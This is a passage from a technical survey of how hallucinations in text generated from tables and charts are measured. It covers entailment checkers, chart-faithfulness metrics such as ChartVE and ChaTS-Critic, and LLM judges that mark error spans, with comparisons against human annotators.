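- **Old:** tables from LoTNLG, a version of LogicNLG.
- **New:** 100 tables from February to May 2025 with the same mix of topics, 73 of them about sport.
- **New and balanced:** 200 tables from the same months, divided evenly among the four topics.

Six open models from 2024 and 2025 wrote one-sentence "insights" about the tables: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3 24B, Magistral and a 70B DeepSeek R1 model. One prompt specified the kind of statement, such as a count or a comparison, and another let the model choose.

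Crowd workers marked errors in the output of four models, using Kasner and Dušek's categories. They checked 250 insights per model for each set, from 50 tables. The table below shows the total number of spans marked incorrect, misleading or not checkable per 100 insights. It excludes spans marked "other".

| Model | Old | New | New and balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 43 | 31 | 34 |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B) | 42 | 32 | 37 |
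| Llama 3.3 | 48 | 41 | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 52 | 45 | 43 |
| All four | 46 | 37 | 39 |

Every model made fewer errors on the new tables, but Onderková and colleagues found that the models also wrote simpler sentences about them. For example, a sentence about a new table gave France's qualifying group, while one about an old table counted the episodes with ratings above 16%. The drop in errors therefore doesn't mean that the models read unfamiliar tables better. They also misread some of the new tables, including one that listed only the awards won by the film *Bird*, from which a model concluded that *Bird* had won more than any other film at a festival.

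The trained checkers, TAPAS and TAPEX, gave different results. With the prompt that prescribed the kind of statement, TAPAS scores fell by 8 to 12 points for all four models between the old and new sets. TAPEX scores changed little until the topics changed too, and then fell significantly for four of the six models.

Some of that fall came from empty outputs rather than unfaithful text. The TAPEX score counts an empty output as wrong, while the TAPAS score counts it as correct. DeepSeek's TAPEX score dropped from 84.6 on the old tables to 75.2 on the balanced set, while its share of empty outputs rose from 1% to 7%. Without the empty outputs, the drop is about half as large.

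The correlation with human annotations was 0.12 for TAPAS, 0.11 for TAPEX, and 0.53 for an LLM judge, Llama 3.3, which was given almost the same instructions as the crowd workers. The paper reports no inter-annotator agreement, and careless annotation would lower all three correlations. But careless annotation can't be the main reason TAPAS and TAPEX did poorly, because the LLM judge did much better against the same annotations.

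The study's correlations combine the old and new tables, so they don't show that the new tables reduced TAPEX's correlation from 0.80 to 0.11. The study also seems to compare individual insights, while Zhao and colleagues compared averages for systems that ranged from poor to good. The results do show that a TAPEX verdict on a single sentence from a 2025 model is a very weak predictor of whether a person would find an error in it.

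The program also collected tables in German, French, Russian, Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, although Swedish yielded only 54 pages, compared with 531 for English. The models wrote insights in German, French and Russian, which TAPAS and TAPEX can't check directly. The Llama judge rated the French insights slightly higher than the English, the German slightly lower and the Russian about the same. No human annotators checked the insights in these languages, so the comparison depends entirely on the judge.

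### Where the cheaper metrics still help

The older metrics run quickly, cost almost nothing and always give the same text the same score. A developer can run one after every change to a model and investigate any sudden drop in the score. Dušek considers such scores good only for comparison, because they don't show why a text did well or badly. Comparisons are most reliable between systems that differ widely in quality and write texts of similar length.

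The entailment check is also useful for individual texts when they describe short records with a fixed set of attributes. Dušek and Kasner suggest using it to filter or rank outputs. For example, a company that generates product descriptions could reject any output that fails and either generate another or send it to an editor, so a false alarm would waste only a little time. Fact extraction suits text full of numbers, such as match reports and financial summaries, because a person can check each extracted fact and see why it failed.

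Researchers also use these methods in training. In *Incorporating Consistency Verification into Neural Data-to-Document Generation* (2018), Nie, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model when the facts extracted from its text matched the data, while ul Islam and colleagues used an entailment model to clean reference texts. A metric used as a reward is no longer an independent test of that model, because the model may have learned to satisfy the metric without becoming more faithful.

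None of these scores can replace a hallucination rate measured by human annotators. Before using a score on a new kind of data, a developer should have people annotate a sample of outputs and compare their annotations with the scores text by text.

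## Automatic checks of text against a chart

Metrics for tables use values that a program can look up. When the source is a picture of a chart, the program must first estimate the values from the heights of bars and the positions of lines. If its estimates are wrong, it can reject a correct caption or accept a wrong one.

### Reading values from pixels

*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models recover the data table behind a chart. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the rows, columns and headers right for 194 of 200 charts. A second test used 50 other charts, each drawn with and without the values printed on it. When Gemini filled in the whole table, its values were off by 1.3% on average with printed values and by 7.2% without. Wrong values are harder to notice than a missing row because the table still looks complete.

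On 3,600 charts without printed values, the best general-purpose model, GLM-4.5V, had an average error of 5.9% of the largest value in the chart. On an unlabelled version of the road-rage chart, that would be about 3 percentage points. The bars for making a rude gesture (17%) and feeling in danger (13%) are 4 points apart, so a model that read the first 3 points too low and the second 3 points too high would reverse their order. Error also varies with the type of chart. Gemini's average error was 3.8% on bar charts but 28% on radar charts, which plot values around a circle. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), area charts were the hardest of the types tested.

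Misreading a chart also affects models' judgements about text. In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models the same claims from scientific papers with the same data, once as a table and once as a chart. Eleven of the models did better with the table. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the F1 score averaged over supported and refuted claims was 86 with tables and 69 with charts. Two students who checked 50 of the claims scored 94 with tables and 96 with charts, so the charts contained the necessary information. The size of the gap depends on the charts and claims. On a second dataset, the same model scored only two points lower with charts than with tables.

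### ChartVE: a question about each sentence

Huang and colleagues built ChartVE to check captions like those they had collected in CHOCOLATE. It is a version of UniChart, the small chart model that also generated some of the CHOCOLATE captions. ChartVE takes the chart image and one sentence, with the question "Does the image entail this statement?", and outputs "yes" or "no".

Before a language model picks a word, it gives every candidate a number, called a logit, which is higher for likelier words. ChartVE turns the logits for "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1:

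s(chart, sentence) = e^(l_yes) / (e^(l_yes) + e^(l_no))

For example, logits of 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no" give a score of 0.27. The caption's score is the lowest score of any of its sentences:

S(chart, caption) = min s(chart, sentence)

If the three sentences about road rage scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the caption would score 0.2.

ChartVE needed a large set of true and false sentences about charts, which didn't exist. The researchers assembled about 595,000 examples from older datasets. The true ones were sentences from captions, along with questions and answers reworded as statements. A program then made false ones in three ways:

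- **Values and labels:** It replaced a value in a true sentence with another from the same column of the chart's data. "53% had received a rude gesture" could become "4% had received a rude gesture", which is the mistake in the road-rage output.
- **Trends:** It replaced words such as "increase" with their opposites.
- **Context:** It paired the chart with a sentence about a different chart.

This is an easy way to get training data, but none of the false examples exaggerates a real trend, as "sharply" can. A sentence about another chart is also much easier to reject than a plausible addition such as the online survey. Some of the "true" examples probably weren't supported by their charts, because many came from the human-written captions in *Chart-to-Text*, which often add outside information. If a caption mentioned driving licences, ChartVE would have learned to answer "yes" to that unsupported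 detail.

### Agreement with people on CHOCOLATE

Huang and colleagues compared ChartVE and other methods with the human labels in CHOCOLATE. They divided the captions into three groups by the systems that wrote them: GPT-4V and Bard (Google's chatbot in 2023); GPT-4 working from tables extracted by a model called DePlot; and three small models trained on charts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the method and the annotators order a pair of captions the same way. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

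| Method | Captions by GPT-4V and Bard | Captions by DePlot + GPT-4 | Captions by small chart models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartVE | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4V | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DePlot + GPT-4 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Bard | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| QAFactEval (text only) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SummaC (text only) | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

SummaC and QAFactEval compare a caption with a reference caption and never use the chart. They did badly on all three groups because a chart contains many more facts than its reference caption, so a correct sentence often states a fact the reference doesn't include.

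No method was best on every group. ChartVE led on captions by GPT-4V and Bard, but did worse on those by DePlot and GPT-4. Huang and colleagues suspect this was because GPT-4 sometimes wrote about "columns" and "entries", words missing from ChartVE's training data.

These correlations are low partly because of how tau works. Annotators labeled each caption as having an error or not, and over 80% had one. With labels like these, the usual version of tau can't exceed about 0.55 for a method that gives graded scores, such as ChartVE. The area under the ROC curve is easier to interpret. For captions by GPT-4V and Bard, it was 0.646, which means that given one caption with an error and one without, ChartVE scores the correct one higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

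That is still weak, and most of the methods did worst on the captions by GPT-4V and Bard. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors the models made. The small models often wrote nonsense or described things that weren't in the chart, which a checker can detect without reading any values. To catch many of the errors by GPT-4V and Bard, a checker has to compare a point with an axis, so it must read the chart more accurately than the model that wrote the caption.

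Length probably contributes too. The captions by GPT-4V and Bard averaged 7.5 sentences, compared with 2.3 for the small models. Suppose a checker scores each caption by its lowest-scoring sentence and wrongly gives a low score to one correct sentence in ten. It would then give a low score to about 22% of correct captions with 2.3 sentences (1 − 0.9^2.3) and 55% of those with 7.5.

Bard and GPT-4V were also judging captions they had written themselves. In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4V and their own system correct these captions. GPT-4V then accepted 61% of the captions it had corrected and 36% of those their system had corrected, although human annotators found fewer errors in their system's captions.

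### ChaTS-Critic: extract a table, then check

Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi*, separated reading the chart from checking the text. Their metric, ChaTS-Critic, works in four steps:

1. DePlot extracts a data table from the image.
2. PaLM-2, a Google language model from 2023, reads the table and one sentence of the summary, explains its reasoning and concludes that the sentence is true or false.
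3. PaLM-2 repeats this eight times, and the sentence's score is the share of "true" verdicts.
4. The program compares each score with a threshold of 0.75 and calculates the share of sentences that pass.

F(summary) = sentences that pass / all sentences

If PaLM-2 judged the road-rage output correctly, only the first of its three sentences would pass, and the output would score 0.33. Unlike ChartVE's minimum, this score gives partial credit.

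To test the metric, ten researchers labelled the sentences in several sets of summaries for 60 Statista charts. The last column below is calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Summaries | Sentences people found supported | ChaTS-Critic's accuracy | Unsupported sentences it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 60% | 82% | 67% |
| By PaLM-2 | 75% | 81% | 52% |
| By PaLM-2, best of ten according to ChaTS-Critic | 89% | 92% | 34% |

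The 92% accuracy in the last row is only slightly better than the 89% that accepting every sentence would have achieved. ChaTS-Critic had already chosen these summaries, so the remaining errors were mostly ones it couldn't detect. This selection also favoured simple sentences. The share of sentences that people considered relevant fell from 69% to 57% when ChaTS-Critic chose the summaries and removed sentences that failed its check.

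PaLM-2 and the human raters may have disagreed in some cases because they followed different rules. In the example verdicts in PaLM-2's prompt, a definition counts as false if the table doesn't mention it, but the human raters could accept a definition they knew to be correct.

ChaTS-Critic agreed with human labels much better than metrics that use a reference text. For whole summaries by PaLM-2, its correlation with the labels was 0.41, compared with 0.15 for BLEU and −0.30 for PARENT. Its performance also depended on the checking model. A smaller PaLM-2 was only 71% accurate on the human-written summaries, and checkers trained on TabFact did so poorly on Statista charts that the researchers left out their results.

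Extraction errors had little effect in this test, since replacing DePlot's tables with the original data changed F1 by less than one point. The original tables sometimes gave more decimal places than a person could read from the chart, so DePlot's rounded values could be an advantage.

But DePlot had trained on similar charts. On VisText, Huang and colleagues scored its tables at only 16 out of 100, rising to 78 after further training on that dataset. Some of that gain may have come from learning the expected table format, but the difference suggests that a good result on Statista charts may not hold for other charts.

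Krichene and colleagues also describe a failure on a Portuguese chart that showed, by level of education, the share of recent mothers who had received at least three doses of a malaria drug. DePlot's table left out the subtitle that explained this, and the resulting summary wrongly stated that 26% of women had a secondary or higher education. ChaTS-Critic checked the summary against the same incomplete table and accepted the sentence.

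### ChartCap: redraw the chart

Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025), in *ChartCap*, test a caption by having a model redraw the chart from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the caption into plotting code. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again until it runs. An image encoder then converts both charts into vectors, and the Visual Consistency Score is their average cosine similarity over N captions:

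VCS = (1/N) × Σ similarity(original chart, redrawn chart)

A companion measure, OCRScore, runs text recognition on both images and calculates the F1 of the words and numbers they share.

One of their examples is an area chart of British poultry prices from 2005 to 2015. A human-written caption gives the title and correctly states that the price increased. A caption by a model they trained also describes the peak in 2013 and the later decline. A third caption, by Claude, wrongly calls the chart a line graph.

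| Caption | Image similarity | OCRScore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.942 | 0.533 |
| Human | 0.940 | 0.452 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.920 | 0.207 |

The human caption describes the trend correctly but scores lower than the trained model's because it gives too little detail to reproduce the curve. The score therefore combines faithfulness with coverage. A caption that correctly described only the longest bar in the road-rage chart would lose points for the four missing bars.

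People also compared pairs of captions. VCS gave the higher score to the caption that people considered more accurate in 77% of comparisons, compared with 67% for BERTScore. However, people may also prefer detailed captions, so this result doesn't show that VCS can detect a wrong number in an otherwise good caption.

Another test suggests that the score often misses wrong values. When the researchers corrected errors by hand, fixing an invented axis raised the score by 6.1% and adding a missing data series raised it by 4.7%, but correcting a wrong maximum or minimum raised it by only 1.3%. A chart with one bar at the wrong height still looks much like the original, even though that bar may be the most important mistake for a reader.

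### ChartFI: judge the description against the image

In *ChartFI*, Wang and colleagues split descriptions into insights, which are single statements about things like a value, a comparison or a trend. They then tested whether this helps with checking. They varied two things:

- **Input:** The checker received either the original description or the list of insights.
- **Method:** A multimodal model judged the text directly against the image, or it extracted the data and a language model wrote code to test the text against them.

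The four combinations checked 16 descriptions containing 938 points, which two of the researchers had labelled. Judging the original description directly against the image worked best, with an F1 of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. Checking insights with code had a recall of only 0.73.

Both extra steps introduced errors. Splitting sometimes dropped words of degree. Code could run without problems but test the wrong thing, for example by accepting a claimed cluster of points if even one point was in the area. Faulty logic of this kind caused 20% of all errors, even though only two of the four combinations used code.

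Wang and colleagues therefore use Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the original description directly, and use the insights only for counting:

Faithfulness = 1 − incorrect insights / all insights

The road-rage output makes five claims, three of which are unsupported or wrong, so a strict judge would give it 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Padding the output with supported claims would raise this score, just as it would lower an error rate per sentence.

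Three other metrics measure the quality of the description. The table shows how closely each metric's ranking matched the experts' (Spearman correlation), and how closely pairs of experts agreed.

| Metric | What it measures | Metric and expert | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Share of insights without an error | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Coverage | Overlap with the insights in a reference description, as F1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
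| Informativeness | Average weight of the insights by level | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Acuity | Use of domain knowledge, scored from 1 to 5 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Informativeness uses Lundgard and Satyanarayan's four levels. The basic weights are 1 for statements about how the chart is built, 6 for statistics, and 7 each for trends and for context. The weight of a level increases if the reference description devotes more of its insights to it:

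weight of a level = basic weight × e^p / sum of this product over all four levels

where p is the level's share of the insights in the reference. The formula doesn't consider whether an insight is true, so an invented trend earns as much as a real one. Informativeness therefore makes sense only alongside Faithfulness.

A correlation of 0.81 for Faithfulness is close to the agreement between experts, but the evidence is limited. One expert scored each of the 80 descriptions. The comparison between experts used only two pairs of experts, and each pair scored six descriptions. The descriptions also came from seven models of very different quality, which makes them easier to rank than several good descriptions by the same model. These results can't be compared directly with those on CHOCOLATE, which used yes-or-no labels and a different correlation measure.

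### Choosing between the designs

Researchers disagree mainly about whether to extract a table from the chart first. Wang and colleagues object that errors in the table carry over into the verdict, especially for complex charts. Krichene and colleagues had also tried models that took the image directly as input, but got their best results with a table. Both findings could be right, since Wang and colleagues used newer models, and their charts included many heatmaps and figures with several panels, which are hard to turn into a table. On CHOCOLATE, GPT-4V's verdicts from the image agreed more with human judgments than GPT-4's verdicts from DePlot's table in all three groups.

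A table still makes wrong verdicts easier to diagnose, because a person can compare it with the chart and see whether the error came from misreading the data or from faulty reasoning. A model that judges the text directly against the chart may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the text, for example by confusing two colours in the legend. It may also favour text by related models. *ChartFI* uses one Gemini model to score another, and its check with GPT-5.4 as a second judge covered only Acuity.

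Wang and colleagues object to *ChartCap* because real descriptions summarise a chart and rarely give enough detail to redraw it. Redrawing the chart is a better test of captions meant to replace it, such as a full description for a blind reader, than of a two-sentence summary in a news article.

The designs also treat unsupported statements differently. Suppose a correct caption for the road-rage chart adds that the survey took place online. ChaTS-Critic should reject this because the table doesn't mention it. ChartVE may accept it because its "true" examples included human captions with similar background. Redrawing the chart is unlikely to reveal the problem, since the statement doesn't change any bar or axis. A multimodal judge could accept or reject it, depending on whether its instructions count true background information as an error.

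## Language models as error annotators

An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to do a human annotator's job. It reads the source and the output, then lists the errors it finds. Unlike TAPEX or ChartVE, it needs no training on labelled examples, so researchers can switch to a new kind of data or a new set of error categories by rewriting the prompt. It is also cheaper than human annotation, which cost about ten times as much as annotation by GPT-4 in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*.

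### From the prompt to marked words

Kasner and Dušek used gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. They gave it the data, the text and the same four error categories as the crowd workers: incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other. GPT-4 had to list the errors in the order in which they occurred, with a reason, the exact words and a category for each. For the road-rage output, a correct list would look roughly like this:

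| Reason | Text | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The chart gives 53% for receiving a rude gesture. | 4% | Incorrect |
| The chart has no information on how the survey took place. | online | Not checkable |
| The chart has no information on licences. | valid US driving licence | Not checkable |

A language model writes from left to right, so it has to give its reason before the category if the reason is to influence the choice and not just justify it. Kasner and Dušek had the impression that asking for reasons made the annotations more precise, but they didn't test this formally. They didn't ask the crowd workers for reasons because that would have made the task much more complicated.

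A program then searches the text for each listed span, starting where the previous match ended. It can mark the wrong span when the same words occur twice. Suppose a model writes, "53% of drivers had received a rude gesture and 53% had made one," and only the second figure is wrong. If the judge returns just "53%", the program will mark the first. The search also fails if the judge lists the errors out of order, because the program only searches forward.

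### Three ways to point at a word

A judge can mark errors by copying out the wrong words (matching), rewriting the whole text with tags around the errors (tagging), or giving the position of each error as numbers (indexing). Dušek shows how each method can fail on the sentence "There going to their house over their", in which the first and last words are wrong.

| Method | What the model writes | What can go wrong |
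|---|---|---|
| Tagging | The whole sentence, with tags around the errors | It changes "There" to "They're" while copying, so the copy no longer matches the original. |
| Indexing | Characters 0–5 and 30–35 | The second range covers "r the". The last word is at 32–37. |
| Matching | "There" and "their" | "Their" occurs twice, and only the second one is wrong. |

Copying mistakes are a particular problem when looking for errors, because the model may correct the very words it is supposed to mark.

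Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, tested these methods with four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were finding names, grammar mistakes and translation errors, plus an artificial task in which the model had to find certain occurrences of a word pattern in a random list of words. These are the hard F1 scores, out of 100, for Llama 3.3 70B on two of the tasks:

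| Method | Names | Word patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Indexing | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Indexing, with position numbers added to the text | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Matching | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| Matching, with the number of the occurrence | 81.6 | 86.5 |

Plain indexing did badly on every task because language models are poor at counting characters. Writing the positions into the text helped a lot with names, but probably made the text harder for the model to process. Matching failed mainly on the word patterns, which repeat by design. Requiring the model to also identify which occurrence was wrong raised the score by 38 points. In ordinary text, where most wrong phrases occur only once, this requirement made no clear difference.

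Tagging was the most consistent method, but it requires the model to repeat the whole text. With matching, the length of the answer depends on the number and length of the errors. Dušek says his group generally uses matching and asks for a reason with each span.

Semin and colleagues also developed a stricter kind of matching called LogitMatch. It only lets the model start a span with a token that occurs in the text, and then either continue with the words that follow there or end the span. This prevents copying mistakes such as writing "Saint-Gaudens" when the text has "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces. On grammar mistakes, LogitMatch raised the score of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 15.5 to 23.0, but tagging scored 31.3. LogitMatch can't distinguish between identical phrases in the text.

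A program can also force the judge to answer in a fixed format, so that every answer is readable. But this sometimes made the answers worse, because it kept models from reasoning through the problem first, as they occasionally did when free to write anything. Models with a separate reasoning stage avoid this, but they are slower and sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer.

Semin and colleagues didn't test data-to-text generation. The closest task they tested was finding translation errors, where even tagging scored only 10 to 14. Better ways of locating spans therefore solve only a small part of the problem, because deciding what is wrong is the harder part.

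### GPT-4 and the crowd workers

Kasner and Dušek had both GPT-4 and crowd workers annotate 500 outputs from each of four models.

| Model | Errors per output, people | Errors per output, GPT-4 | Outputs with an error, people | Outputs with an error, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.39 | 2.42 | 61% | 76% |
| Zephyr | 2.58 | 3.58 | 76% | 89% |
| Llama 2 | 3.18 | 3.90 | 86% | 94% |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.12 | 81% | 93% |

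GPT-4 found more errors than the crowd workers did in every model's texts, but its ranking of the four models matched theirs on both measures, including the reversal between Llama 2 and Mistral.

The crowd workers and GPT-4 agreed much less about which words were wrong. The crowd workers marked 21.9% of all words and GPT-4 marked 20.7%, but they gave the same category to only 6.3% of all words. If they had marked words at random at these rates, about 2% would have matched. With the crowd workers' marks as the reference, GPT-4's precision is 6.3/20.7 and its recall is 6.3/21.9, so hard F1 is about 0.30.

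GPT-4 and the crowd workers also used the categories differently. GPT-4 labelled 14.2% of words "incorrect" and 4.3% "not checkable", compared with 10.1% and 7.8% for the crowd workers. Both labelled around 2% of words "misleading", but they agreed on only 0.1%.

Kasner and Dušek measured the correlation between GPT-4's error annotations and those of crowd workers at three levels. It was weak for single words, stronger for the number of errors in an output, and strongest for averages over a whole kind of data, such as weather forecasts. When two people annotated the same 100 outputs, their agreement followed the same pattern, so the pattern isn't peculiar to GPT-4.

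### Why rankings can hold when single marks don't

Some of the disagreement about which words to highlight is harmless, because annotators who highlight different amounts of text for the same error still each count one error.

A judge's real mistakes can also leave the ranking of models intact if they affect all models alike. Suppose a judge finds 60% of the errors and adds one false mark per output. A model that makes one error per output would get a count of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and a model that makes three would get 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. The order is right even though both counts are wrong. With hundreds of outputs, it doesn't matter much which errors the judge misses.

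The gap between the models shrinks, though, from 2 errors to 1.2. Similarly, the crowd workers found 0.67 more errors per output in Mistral's texts than in Llama 2's, while GPT-4 found only 0.22 more. A somewhat noisier judge or a smaller sample could have reversed the ranking of these two models.

A ranking can also be wrong if the judge makes more false marks on one model's texts than on another's. Suppose model C makes 1.2 errors per output and model D makes 1.5, but C writes longer texts, so the same judge makes 1.5 false marks per output for C and 1 for D. It would then count 2.2 errors for C and 1.9 for D, and rank C below D even though C makes fewer errors.

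The strong agreement on averages for each kind of data doesn't show that the judge can separate two similar models. Weather forecasts had far more errors than short descriptions of people or companies, and even a crude judge would detect that difference.

Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) gave LLM judges and people the same instructions in a shared task on data-to-text generation in English and Spanish. The two groups usually ranked the systems alike, but the LLMs gave higher scores. GPT-4, by contrast, was harsher than the crowd workers when marking errors, so LLM judges aren't consistently stricter or more lenient than people. An error rate from an LLM judge therefore can't replace a human one, even when the rankings match.

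### Comparing models with better annotators

Crowd workers make many mistakes, so a language model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Dušek and colleagues therefore compared language models with experts and carefully selected crowd workers at marking errors in data-to-text generation, translation errors and propaganda techniques. The data-to-text part had 1,200 test outputs about weather, phones and football. After a small study of different prompts, they chose one that worked across all the tasks, and they used span F1 and gamma to measure agreement.

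Agreement was low overall, both among people and between people and models. But on the data-to-text outputs, the best models agreed with the human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other on average, as measured by soft F1. Models that reason before answering mostly did better than those that don't. Results varied by task, so Dušek recommends testing a judge on each new task before relying on it.

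A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if the people make different mistakes. Suppose two annotators each judge 80% of statements correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of statements. A model that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, will agree with either of them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Even a perfect model would agree with each annotator on only 80% of statements, so a low score can reflect the people's mistakes as well as the model's.

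The researchers had annotations by crowd workers and language models checked without revealing which group had made them. About half of the models' annotations were fully correct, compared with 45% of the crowd workers'. Dušek says the models tend to nitpick, marking things that are not really errors. Annotating a thousand outputs cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with a language model.

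Although half the method's marks are wrong, Dušek defends it by arguing that the task is hard for people too, and that a model that does about as well for much less money is a good alternative. This is a fair argument for replacing crowd workers with a model, but it doesn't make the error counts accurate. Checking the marks can reveal false ones, but not how many errors the annotators overlooked.

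Both kinds of mistake affect a hallucination rate. If researchers know the judge's precision and recall from a sample that people have annotated carefully, they can correct for them:

estimated errors = marked errors × precision / recall

For example, if a judge marks four errors per output, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8, the estimated number of real errors per output is 4 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 2.5. This correction works only if the sample used to estimate precision and recall resembles the outputs being measured. Precision will usually be lower for a very faithful model, because its outputs contain fewer real errors but almost as many places where the judge could mark an error that isn't real.

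### Combining several judges

A company can change or withdraw a closed model such as GPT-4, which makes old results hard to reproduce. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *OpeNLGauge*, built a judge entirely from open models. It works in three steps:

1. Five models with 27 to 123 billion parameters each read the source and the text. They list error spans with an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5, then give an overall score from "unacceptable" to "excellent".
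2. A program averages the five scores. It discards the error list of any model whose score is at least one point and two standard deviations from the average.
3. A sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, merges the remaining lists so that each error appears only once.

The filter can rarely have any effect, because one of five scores can be two standard deviations from their average only if the other four are identical.

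Running six large models is slow, so Kartáč and colleagues also used the ensemble to annotate about 38,000 examples and trained a single 8-billion-parameter model on them. Five experts then checked the spans and explanations for 40 texts from RotoWire, the basketball collection, and also checked those from TIGERScore, an older judge that marks spans too.

| Judge | Errors reported | Correct spans | Correct explanations |
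|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 366 | 83% | 63% |
| Small model | 308 | 72% | 39% |
| TIGERScore | 65 | 32% | 38% |

TIGERScore's figure is low partly because of its output format, which gave no span for 42 of its 65 errors. The small model found nearly as many errors as the ensemble but explained them much less well, so a developer would often see the right words marked but with a wrong explanation.

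Of the ensemble's annotations, 83% were correct, far more than the half that were correct in the comparison with crowd workers, but the ensemble's texts were probably easier to annotate. Thomson and Reiter's basketball reports had about 20 errors each, and when errors are that common, even a careless annotation has a good chance of marking one. The ensemble correctly marked only about eight spans per text, so if its texts had a similar number of errors, it missed more than half of them.

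Combining models improved the overall scores. On two sets of news summaries that people had checked for factual consistency, the ensemble's average correlation with the human labels was 0.69. Its five members scored between 0.61 and 0.66 individually, and GPT-4 scored 0.64. On other tasks, some smaller combinations did better than all five, but none did so consistently.

### When the score ignores the errors

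Many judges list errors and then give an overall score, which the errors appear to explain. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) tested whether they do by editing the list and having the model produce the score again. They used three open models on summaries and short stories. Each model is a member of the *OpeNLGauge* ensemble or a close relative of one.

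In an example from Dušek's slides, a summary reports that a company's shares "fell sharply" when they had risen, and that a competitor's "profits soared" when they had plunged. The judge lists both errors as fairly minor and rates the summary "good". Raising the severity of both errors improves the rating to "very good", while removing only the second error lowers it to "fair".

Most edits had no effect at all. These are the shares of scores that changed on the summaries from QAGS, where the judge had to assess factual consistency:

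| Change to the list | Nemotron 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one error | 37% | 35% | 34% |
| Remove two errors | 36% | 80% | 50% |
| Raise every severity by 2 | 21% | 60% | 28% |
| Add a critical error covering the whole text | 51% | 47% | 24% |

The added critical error came with an explanation that the problem "completely compromises the quality of this text", yet Qwen kept its original score three times out of four. Across all tests, removing errors typically lowered the score in 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some combinations of model and quality criterion. The models' scores generally depended more on how serious an explanation sounded than on its severity number.

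It is sometimes reasonable for the score to stay the same when the list of errors changes. A score from 1 to 5 is coarse, so a text with four errors may rightly get the same score as one with five. The judge could also still see the source and the text, so it should ignore an invented critical error added to the list for a good summary. But then the score comes from the judge's own reading of the text, and the list of errors doesn't explain it.

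The problem affects overall scores but not error counts, because a program that adds up the marked errors will always give a lower count when one disappears. TIGERScore similarly adds up penalties for the errors it marks, although Terentowicz and colleagues note that its scores correlate less well with human judgments. To measure a hallucination rate, researchers should count the marked errors rather than ask the judge for an overall score.

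### Favouring certain texts

Judges can also prefer some texts for reasons unrelated to quality. Terentowicz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position in the prompt, and their own answers. In another experiment, the LLM metric G-Eval preferred summaries by language models to human-written ones, even when the human-written ones were better. Judges also confuse criteria, for example by lowering a faithfulness score because the text is badly written.

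For this reason, Kasner and Dušek didn't include GPT-4 among the models they tested. They did include GPT-3.5, which comes from the same company, and their results give no sign that GPT-4 was biased towards it. GPT-4 found 74% more errors than the crowd workers did in GPT-3.5's texts, 39% more in Zephyr's, 23% more in Llama 2's and 7% more in Mistral's. If such a bias had made GPT-4 miss errors in GPT-3.5's texts, the increase for GPT-3.5 should have been the smallest. This is only one pair of models, and a model may still miss more errors when it judges its own texts.

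Most of the evidence on favouritism concerns scores or choices between two texts. Marking errors depends less on taste, because the judge must identify particular words and compare them with the data. But even without favouritism, a model that misreads data, such as a chart, while writing a text may misread it the same way when checking that text.

Using a judge from a different company reduces both risks. Song and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as GPT-5.1 to count errors. Two judges can still make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. A more direct test is to have people annotate some outputs from every model in the comparison, then check whether the judge overcounts or undercounts by the same amount for each.

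### Newer judges and open-ended errors

A judge given fixed categories can report only errors that fit them. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025), the judge describes the most important problem in each output in free text. A second step takes these descriptions one at a time and either adds each to an existing error type or starts a new one. The developer gets a list of common problems with counts. One example is replying to a rude sentence instead of rewriting it politely.

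Chirkova and colleagues compared language model judges' descriptions of errors with human ones for 297 faulty answers from 12 datasets, including translation, maths and question answering. GPT-4o's description matched the human one in 66% of cases. Qwen 2.5's match rate rose sharply with model size, from 31% with 1.5 billion parameters to 56% with 7 billion and 69% with 32 billion. Another language model decided whether two descriptions matched. Models used this way were right about 85% to 90% of the time, so small differences between judges mean little.

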